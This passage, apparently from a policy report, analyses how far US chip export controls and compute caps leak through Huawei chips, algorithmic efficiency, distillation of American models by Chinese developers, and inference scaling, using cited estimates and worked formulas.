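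The leakage rate also depends on what the chips are used for. Huawei's chips are closer to Nvidia's in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. Based on Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's 2026 output has the memory bandwidth of about 1.15 million H100s, and Nvidia's has that of about 21 million. Under the middle case's assumptions, this gives a leakage rate of about 43%, roughly twice the rate for arithmetic. For training, the true rate is probably below 20%, because Huawei's software wastes more of each chip's performance than Nvidia's does. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, performs 60% as well as an H100.

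None of this includes smuggled Nvidia chips. Wondrasek's *Why US AI Chip Export Controls Keep Failing Against Chinese Demand* cites an Epoch AI estimate of a total of between 290,000 and 1.6 million smuggled H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. That total built up over several years, so it can't be used directly in a one-year calculation, but it is large enough to matter compared with Huawei's annual output.

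The estimate also measures leakage only within China. This is the right measure if the aim is to deny a rival military advantage, but not if the aim is to slow AI development as a whole. McGuire notes that Nvidia can barely meet American demand. The chips it doesn't sell to China therefore mostly go to other customers, and the chips that Chinese companies make in response add to the world's total.

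### What makes a chip less governed

Nvidia needs a licence to export H200 chips to China, and the licence has several conditions. Nvidia may send no more than half as many H200s to China as it has shipped to American customers. Before export, an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm that the chips perform as described. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips, and comply with limits on military use. The application must also list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

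The Chip Security Act would make companies verify that their AI chips remain where the government has authorised them to be, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). The bill was still going through Congress in April 2026.

A company that buys Huawei chips in China avoids all of this. It needs no American licence and doesn't have to tell American officials where the chips are or who uses them. Huawei also has little to lose by displeasing the American government. The United States stopped sales of the H20 by imposing a requirement on its American maker, but it cannot stop Huawei's deliveries to Chinese customers in the same way.

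However, the licence conditions cover who uses the chips and for what. They don't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities or add safeguards. A developer that moves from H200s to Ascend chips escapes American supervision of its hardware, which never extended to its safety practices, and Chinese law applies to it either way. Whether its models become riskier depends on how Chinese developers test them. The move changes even less for a company that used to buy A800s or H20s, because Nvidia sold those without a licence.

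The November 2026 rule is more likely to push developers toward less governed computing power. A Chinese company that rents American chips in Malaysia depends on a data centre that Washington can influence, because the operator needs a steady supply of new chips. If the operator can't get a licence, the company may use Huawei chips in China, where Washington has no such influence.

For now there are too few Huawei chips for Chinese companies to switch to them on a large scale. ABC News reports that demand for AI chips in China still exceeds supply, and Huawei can't make many more until it gets more memory. A company that loses its rented chips may outbid another Chinese company for Huawei's, but that doesn't increase the total number of chips. In the carbon leakage formula, this means the substitute's supply barely responds to a higher price. Leakage from a new tightening in 2026 or 2027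 should therefore be lower than the 20% estimated for the limits as a whole.

### A rival industry or a shortage?

Critics say the limits have built up a Chinese industry whose chips will replace American ones. CSIS argues that decades of official pressure had failed to persuade Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and that the controls succeeded by making foreign supply uncertain. Chinese chipmakers could then plan around customers who had no other supplier. Chip factories in China have also turned to domestic suppliers, whose share of the country's chipmaking equipment market rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. ITIF argues that blocking H20 sales speeds up China's efforts to become self-sufficient and costs American companies revenue they need for research.

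McGuire sees a shortage in the same industry. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, its computing power relative to Nvidia's would fall to about 2% by 2027, because Nvidia is improving faster. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports his remark and notes that DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing R1, presumably because it couldn't run the model for everyone who wanted it.

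Some evidence fits neither account well. AI Frontiers cites reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been unused, many of them in badly run data centres that state-owned companies had built. It also finds that the limits had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models by mid-2025, partly because developers found ways to manage with less computing power.

The two accounts are largely compatible, because one relies on market share and the other on quantity. Chinese companies can supply half of the Chinese market while that market remains much smaller than it would have been with free access to Nvidia. The accounts also cover different periods. The shortage is happening now, whereas most of the benefit to China's chip industry would come later, if it comes. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* takes a position between the two,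 arguing that controls are still worth having but can at best slow China's efforts.

Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that leakage could fall before it rises. In 2028, with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents. China might otherwise have bought a fifth of Nvidia's output, or nearly 20 million, so the leakage rate would be about 5%. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million in 2030, enough to replace 60–90% of what China might otherwise have bought if Nvidia's output stayed at its 2028 level. Nvidia's output will almost certainly grow, so the actual rate should be lower, but it could still be several times the rate for 2026.

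How soon that happens depends largely on the separate controls that the United States and its allies place on the machines used to make advanced processors and memory. AI Frontiers argues that, with free access to those machines, China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, would probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips. Huawei could then have replaced far more of Nvidia's lost sales. Limits on finished chips leak relatively little because equipment controls hold back the substitutes, so a government that relaxed equipment controls while tightening chip limits would increase the leakage rate.

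## Algorithms that need less compute

A developer that can't get more chips can still train more capable models on the chips it has, because better training methods and better data reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. Controls on chipmaking equipment don't slow these improvements, and once a developer publishes a method, anyone can copy it.

Researchers express an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain:

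compute-equivalent gain = compute needed with the old method ÷ compute needed with the new method

If the old method takes 10^25 FLOP to reach some level of performance and the new one takes 2 × 10^24, the gain is a factor of 5.

### How fast the requirement falls

In the best-known estimate, Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models in 2024 and found that the compute needed for a given performance had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Some newer estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates either 16-fold or nearly 60-fold a year, based on models released between 2023 and 2025.

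How long a compute limit stays useful depends heavily on which figure applies. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need only 10^25 in just over two years if the requirement falls threefold each year. If it falls tenfold each year, this takes one year, and if it falls 60-fold, less than seven months.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure covers only pre-training, the longest stage. Scher's figures include later training, such as teaching a model to reason before it answers, and measure how quickly other developers catch up after one model has reached a given score. Catching up is easier than leading because followers know the score is achievable and can train on a stronger model's outputs. Scher therefore warns against reading the result as the rate at which methods improve at the frontier.

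The estimates of 16-fold and 60-fold a year come from different ways of averaging. Scher measured the yearly fall in compute separately for twelve levels of test score. The median fall is 16-fold, and a weighted average, which gives no weight to the three highest levels, is 57-fold, or roughly 60. Leaving out one level, where compute fell about 30,000-fold a year, lowers the weighted average to about 25-fold. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200.

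Experiments that hold more constant produce lower estimates. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found a combined gain of only 1.57-fold a year. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. They caution that their models were too small to benefit from some improvements, and that careful data selection may matter less for large models.

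Estimates of algorithmic progress may not support one another even when they agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that, of three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year, two concern training a model and the third concerns running one. For a limit on training compute, it is reasonable to work on the assumption that the compute needed falls several-fold a year, but the evidence can't narrow the rate much further.

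### What it takes to find a better method

A compute limit would stay effective for longer if it also slowed the search for better methods, which it might do because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) was the first quantitative study of how much they need. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

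Barnett listed 36 pre-training innovations that went into Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the three earlier models they built on. For each one, Barnett went back to the original paper, added up the FLOP used in all its experiments, and worked out the combined speed of the chips. Some papers gave too little detail for one or both figures. These are five of the examples:

| Innovation | What it does | FLOP used | Chip speed (trillion operations per second) |
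|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | The basic design of today's language models | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention | Reduces the time chips spend moving data | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Divides the memory needed for training among many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |

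Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have fitted under various caps. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. These limits are extremely strict, since GPT-2 took thousands of times less compute than the EU's threshold and Barnett applied the cap to all of a paper's experiments together rather than to each training run.

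Eight H100s are enough for so much research because small experiments use very little compute in total. At half their top speed, eight H100s could repeat all the experiments in the original transformer paper in under three hours, and those for FlashAttention in under two days. ZeRO needs far more chips, the equivalent of about 50 H100s at once, but hardly any FLOP. A quarter of the innovations Barnett studied used negligible FLOP. Many of these make the same calculation run faster, so researchers can check them without training a whole model.

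However, the requirements are rising. Among innovations that used significant compute, the FLOP grew 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and chip speed grew 2.14-fold a year. Computing performance per dollar improves only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers have also been spending more. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. But even 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and researchers may be using more compute simply because they have it.

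The method undercounts the compute behind each innovation because it leaves out failed experiments and early trials, and often misses the later work of confirming that an idea holds up in large models. These omissions could be large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. The method can also overstate how much compute an innovation needed, because researchers with less compute could have run smaller experiments and abandoned weak ideas sooner.

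Barnett also studied only open models and only pre-training. Leading companies may have found unpublished methods that took much more compute. The count treats every innovation as equally valuable, so a limit that allows half of the innovations doesn't necessarily allow half of the progress.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

A few innovations account for most of the measured gains, and those gains depend on how much compute a developer uses. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern features from a small model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the features gave less than a tenfold gain. When they added published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total was still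 below a hundredfold.

Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the size of the training run. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they estimate that early transformers were 352 times as efficient as LSTMs. A better balance between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else adds 2.6:

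352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be only about 20-fold.

This helps explain how Barnett's results can be right and compute caps still useful. The transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP to develop, which even a very strict cap would have allowed, but most of its benefit came when developers used hundreds of times more compute. Such a cap would have let researchers invent the transformer but kept them from getting much benefit from it. They might not have noticed its importance, since methods that work well at scale can look unremarkable in small tests.

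Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Suppose T is fixed at 10. Improving A from 5 to 10 doubles capability, from 50 to 100. Improving A from 10 to 20 adds nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithm. Under a real cap, some methods would presumably still help, so progress would slow but not stop.

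How far this applies to today's limits is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM results must be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The thresholds now in law are higher still. A developer capped at 10^25 FLOP would also keep nearly all the benefit of the transformer. It would lose only future gains that need larger runs, and nobody knows how big those gains will be.

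Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, 2025) argue that progress can continue under a cap on compute because enough improvements work at every scale. They tested several on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, measuring efficiency gains on a scale where 1 means no change. Two methods that they expected to work mainly at scale made the smaller model less efficient, with gains of 0.67 and 0.52, but nearly broke even in the larger one, at 0.93 and 0.96. Three methods that they expected to help at any size gave a combined gain of 3.5 in the smaller model.

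In the larger model, however, the combined gain from those three methods was only 1.8. They still helped, but the gain halved when the model roughly doubled in size, so it was hardly independent of scale. With only two sizes, both tiny by current standards, the experiment can't show whether the gain would keep shrinking. It does support the more modest conclusion that capability would still improve if compute were frozen.

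### Can researchers replace compute?

A developer that loses compute might make up for it by hiring more researchers, who could choose experiments more carefully. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. Here it is the percentage by which companies increase compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. An elasticity above 1 means researchers and compute replace each other fairly easily, while an elasticity of 0 means companies need them in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

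In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which gave an estimate of 2.58.

To see what that means for a capped developer, suppose that compute and researchers contribute equally to research at first, and a rule then removes 90% of the research compute. Under the production formula that Whitfill and Wu use, keeping up the same research effort would take:

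| Elasticity | Researchers needed |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.5 times as many |
| 1 | 10 times as many |
| 0 | No number would be enough |

Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Each such experiment takes more compute as those models grow. In this version, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their economic model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra researchers would add almost nothing without more experiments.

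In this version, research could continue at its old pace under a cap. If a rule cuts research compute and the size of the largest training run by the same proportion, the company can run as many of these experiments as before, because each one is smaller. But hiring wouldn't speed up the research. A developer could therefore respond to a cap with extra efficiency gains if the elasticity is 2.58, but hardly at all if it is zero.

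The data can't show which is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. As a result, the number of large experiments never changes in their second version, even though that version is about that number. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

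The data also end before AI systems did much research. A developer can now add AI researchers faster than human ones, but the AI researchers need chips to run. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A limit on chips would therefore restrict this labour too, whereas a cap on training runs might not.

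Some forecasts assume that algorithms improve only as fast as the supply of compute for experiments allows. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), halving the growth rate of compute therefore also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Under OpenAI's projections of slower compute growth, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Whitfill and colleagues call the assumption contestable, and it already implies that a compute limit slows the search for better methods.

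### Did scarcity make DeepSeek efficient?

DeepSeek is the most commonly cited example of a company that became more efficient because it lacked chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes DeepSeek's models as an adjustment to American controls, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that hardware shortages forced Chinese developers to find efficient methods.

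The evidence is strongest for the way DeepSeek used its chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, the chips with slowed connections. Large training runs divide the work in two main ways. In data parallelism, groups of chips process different data and then combine their results. In pipeline parallelism, each group handles some of the model's layers and passes its output to the next. Slow connections leave chips idle in both. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), DeepSeek reportedly improved both methods to make up for the H800's limited bandwidth. A company with faster connections would have had less reason to do this work.

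DeepSeek-V3's other main savings are harder to attribute to the chip limits. One is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small part of the model for each token. Sanderson and colleagues trace the idea to 1991 and its use in large language models to work published in 2017 and 2022, mostly before the October 2022 controls. DeepSeek developed only five of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3. That count may overstate DeepSeek's share, since companies tend to cite their own work.

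The size of the saving also needs careful interpretation. Sanderson and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.8 million on better chips. That is an 11-fold difference between models released five months apart. If the compute needed for a given level of performance fell threefold a year, five months would account for a factor of only 1.6. Even a 60-fold yearly fall would account for only 5.5.

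But Meta had not used a mixture of experts. In an earlier test that Sanderson and colleagues cite, that design alone made training about seven times as fast. If it did the same for DeepSeek, the remaining difference is a factor of 1.6, in line with the threefold trend. The match is partly luck, because chip-hours on different chips aren't a precise measure and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. Still, DeepSeek's choice of an existing design could explain most of its advantage over Meta. Epoch AI likewise finds it easy to explain how DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI's o1 within months, because methods improve quickly and a follower can learn a lot from a leader's outputs.

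DeepSeek's founder has complained about bans on advanced chips. This is good evidence that the bans held the company back, since it would have bought more compute if it could. But it isn't evidence that DeepSeek would have cared less about efficiency if it had more chips, because a developer with plenty of compute can also use whatever it saves to train a better model.

Evidence from other companies doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity either. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) describes efficiency gains on unrestricted chips, using Tencent as its main case, but also finds that major Chinese companies were still getting restricted chips. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. That study covered chip companies rather than AI developers, and patent counts don't measure compute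 savings.

Scarcity probably affects which methods researchers look for more than how hard they look. While compute was growing quickly, they had good reason to want methods that would work well in ever larger runs. Barnett expects that under a strict cap, some of them would turn to methods that take less compute to develop and suit smaller systems. This is plausible, but nobody has yet compared similar developers with and without a cap.

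### Efficiency that would have come anyway

Suppose a cap limits a developer to 10^25 FLOP when it would otherwise have used 10^26, and methods become three times as efficient every year with or without the cap. After two years, the capped developer's model matches one that would have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the start. This is almost the level the government wanted to prevent, so unless the government has lowered the cap, it has largely failed to keep the developer below that level. But without the cap, the developer would have reached the equivalent of 9 × 10^26 FLOP. The cap still reduces its effective compute by nine-tenths, and the leakage rate is zero.

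Now suppose scarcity raises the yearly gain from threefold to fourfold. Only the difference counts as leakage:

leakage rate after t years = ((4 ÷ 3)^t − 1) ÷ (10 − 1)

The 10 is the ratio of uncapped to capped compute. Leakage is about 4% after one year and 15% after three, and reaches 100% after eight. If the developer's compute would have kept growing fourfold a year without the cap, leakage after three years is only 0.2%, because the cap removes more compute each year.

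Leakage could also be negative. If the cap leaves researchers with too little compute for experiments and slows the yearly efficiency gain from threefold to twofold, the same formula gives leakage of about −8% after three years. The developer then loses the compute that the cap removes and some of the efficiency it would have gained. Scale-dependent methods would also lower leakage.

Leakage could be much higher if other developers copied the new method. Suppose the capped developer finds a way to make training 30% more efficient, which nobody would have found without the cap. Its own gain is equivalent to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a small fraction of the 9 × 10^25 it lost. But if five rivals outside the cap each use 10^26 FLOP and adopt the method, together they gain the equivalent of 1.5 × 10^26. Leakage is then 170%, and total risk rises even if their models are no riskier per unit of capability.

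This would last only until rivals found the method themselves. It also requires a method that is useful to developers with plenty of compute. DeepSeek's work on slow connections between chips is the clearest case of chip limits causing an efficiency gain, but developers whose chips already have fast connections have the least to gain from copying it.

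## Distillation and longer running time as ways to need less training

A developer that is short of compute can train its model on a stronger model's answers, or accept a weaker model and let it spend longer on each task. Neither option requires inventing a better training method. In both cases, some of the computing behind the model's ability isn't counted in its training total.

### How distillation works

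Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer collects questions, has the teacher answer them, usually with its reasoning written out, and discards the poor answers. The developer then trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, as with any other text.

In an older form of distillation, the student learns from the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carries more information than the token the teacher picks. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that this isn't possible with models that companies sell over the internet, because customers don't see those probabilities.

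A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), gives a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 examples. A team can reuse such examples without paying for the answers again.

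Companies also distil their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese developers of copying its Claude models, describes distillation as a legitimate and common way for leading developers to make cheaper versions of their models.

### What the student's FLOP count leaves out

Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, split the compute used in distillation into two parts:

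writing the answers ≈ 2 × teacher parameters × tokens

training on them ≈ 6 × student parameters × tokens

The teacher needs only two operations per parameter for each token because it generates text without updating its parameters. In one example, a student with 8 billion parameters was trained on about 600 million tokens generated by DeepSeek-R1. Wani and colleagues estimate that making the student took 8.5 × 10^20 FLOP in total, less than 1/2,000 of the computation used to train an ordinary model of the same size.

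That figure omits almost everything. The student was already an ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, before it saw any of DeepSeek's answers, and somebody had to train the teacher too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training of DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. On the other hand, the calculation overstates the cost of the answers, because DeepSeek-R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token. With these corrections, the account looks like this:

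| Step | FLOP | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 4 × 10^24 | 70% |
| Training the student before distillation | 1.7 × 10^24 | 30% |
| Writing the teacher's answers | 4 × 10^19 | Under 0.001% |
| Training the student on the answers | 3 × 10^19 | Under 0.001% |

A regulator who counts only the student's own training gets 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP and misses 70% of the compute that produced the student's ability. Including the generation of training data, as the EU does, hardly changes the result. Even if a teacher used 100 billion parameters per token and generated 400 billion tokens, this would take 8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the EU's threshold. Most of the missing compute was used to train the teacher, and the teacher's developer has already counted it.

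Whether the teacher's training compute belongs in the student's total depends on what the teacher is used for. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. When a teacher already existed or had other uses, distillation produced a better student than ordinary training, up to a compute level that rose with the student's size. When the teacher's training counted toward the budget for a single student, ordinary training always produced the better student.

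Distillation therefore lets other developers match an existing level of capability with less training, but it doesn't reduce the training needed to reach a new level for the first time.

### How much compute it saves

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer approach leading developers' broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. One piece of evidence is that Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens.

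Savings can look larger on a narrow set of tests. Wani and colleagues report that learning from DeepSeek-R1 raised the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 50%. Llama 3.3 70B, which took almost nine times as much compute to train, scored 22.5%. But the larger model hadn't learned to reason at length, so much of the difference may come from that skill rather than from general ability. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the distilled model led by only 49% to 47%.

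Learning from a teacher is also quicker than learning by trial and error. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from 10% to over 41% on the same competition within 150 training updates. Reinforcement learning alone raised its score to about 25% in the same number of updates, and to 35% after 240. However, the teacher had already had 105 steps of reinforcement learning, and updates don't all use the same amount of compute.

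Chip time is a better measure. In *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026), the teacher model took about 50 hours on an H100 chip to write its answers, and the student model took 9.8 hours to learn from them. A developer who buys the answers from another company would need its own chips for only about a sixth of the total chip time.

Training a student model to copy a teacher's reasoning isn't always the best use of compute. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, note that answers with reasoning are 5 to 20 times longer than plain ones, so the same compute could train a larger student on plain answers. They compared the two choices at equal FLOP on 18 tests, using students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Plain answers were the best or nearly the best use of compute in most cases. Reasoning was better only on open-ended tasks, and only for students with at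 least 7 billion parameters.

Small distilled models also lose knowledge before they lose skill at mathematics. Alibaba trains its smaller Qwen3 models on the outputs of its larger ones. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the 4-billion-parameter model scored 97.0% on a set of mathematics problems and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 97.2%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the smaller model scored 56% and the larger one 68%.

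The most capable models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Interconnects explains that generating those attempts takes most of the compute and that another model's attempts can't replace them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, likewise says that copied data is mostly a starting point and that reinforcement learning brings the major gains in capability. A developer with few chips can buy the starting point but still has to do the reinforcement learning itself.

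### The dispute over Chinese distillation

In February 2026, three leading American developers said that others were copying their models on a large scale. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek's employees had systematically collected its models' outputs. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude by three Chinese companies, in breach of its terms. CyberScoop attributes 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic had found five campaigns to distill Claude, with nearly 200 million exchanges, and had attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba.

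Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made the same accusation that month in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because that sum leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek obtained from other companies' models.

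It is true that the student's training total leaves out the teacher's. The claim that distillation is the core of the strategy is harder to support. The NSA, CISA and the FBI list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after the original R1 and V3. These two models could have helped only with later versions, so they can't explain the results that made DeepSeek famous.

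The volume of copying is a poor guide to its effect. In Interconnects' view, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude were too few to matter, but Moonshot and MiniMax together collected an estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve the later stages of training. The developers of Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of comparable data. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that the disclosures don't measure how much China's wider AI industry depends on copying.

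When American officials complained about distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended it as a standard technique. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but promised nothing specific, AsiaOne reports. Distillation isn't illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai suggests that Washington has used the issue to align its own agencies and Congress. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) notes that American developers also build products on Chinese open models.

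An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Kyle Chan, who testified to the House committee on China in April 2026, also thinks distillation can improve models only to a limited extent.

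The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.AI) combined. On a logarithmic scale, a threefold saving from distillation would close about half of a tenfold gap, and a fivefold saving about 70% of it. Distillation could therefore be the largest single factor, with a good part of the gap still closed by better engineering.

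### Did chip limits cause the copying?

A shortage of chips makes distillation more attractive. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because the result of one expensive query can be reused many times. Interconnects argues that Chinese developers have more money than they can spend on chips, so paying to use someone else's model is one of their few ways to get more compute.

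But developers with unrestricted access to chips distil as well. The Zyphra researcher says the company does so because model outputs are much cheaper than human-written data and nearly as good. Beijing encourages distillation partly to make AI cheap enough for factories, a reason that would apply even if chips were plentiful.

Interconnect, a different newsletter from Interconnects, attributes the copying to a lack of data. It argues that independent Chinese laboratories have few users to learn from, while large technology companies can draw on data from their other businesses. Anthropic's September figures weaken this argument, because Alibaba accounted for three-quarters of the exchanges despite having one of the largest online businesses in China.

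Most of the copying would therefore probably have happened without the chip limits, and only the extra part counts as leakage. Suppose a limit cuts a developer's compute from ten units to one, and distillation makes the remaining unit as useful as five. If the developer would have distilled just as much without the limit, the leakage rate is zero. If it would not have distilled at all, it recovers four of the nine units it lost, a leakage rate of 44%. The limit then backfires only if each unit of copied capability is more than 2.25 times as risky as each unit lost.

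Anthropic argues that chip limits reduce distillation, according to *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. This conclusion suits the company, which has long wanted stronger export controls, and it is only partly right. Training on copied answers takes so little compute that no realistic chip limit would prevent it, but the reinforcement learning that follows takes a great deal of compute, which chip limits can restrict.

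### A student needs a teacher

Chip limits on China leave American developers free to keep improving their models, and each improvement gives Chinese developers a better model to distill. But under a compute cap on everyone, no developer could legally train a model above the cap, so distillation would mostly spread capabilities that the cap allows. A limit that slows the leading developers therefore also slows the progress others can make through distillation.

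The effect would reach followers quickly. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that each new generation of open models takes half as long to catch up as the previous one. Distillation is only one reason for the short gap, but followers this close behind could not advance much further if the leaders stopped.

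Student models occasionally outperform their teachers, as Busbridge and colleagues saw in some of their experiments. They also found that making a teacher stronger can eventually make the student worse, because the student can no longer imitate it. Leading developers can keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers, which would leave followers without a teacher even if no new law were passed.

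### Letting a model work longer

Inference scaling means giving a trained model more compute for each task. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. OpenAI's o1, announced in 2024, drew attention to the approach by scoring higher on hard mathematics problems when it worked on them longer.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, estimates that using ten times as much inference compute improves performance about as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pre-training compute. The gains often level off after running time has grown by a few orders of magnitude. The estimate comes from a 2023 study by Epoch AI, so it predates o1 and should be taken as rough. At those rates, a developer that trains with less compute would need this much more running time to make up for it:

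| Training compute reduced to | If 10 times the running time is worth 10 times the training | If it is worth 3 times the training |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 10 times | About 125 times |
| A hundredth | 100 times | About 16,000 times |
| A thousandth | 1,000 times | About 2 million times |

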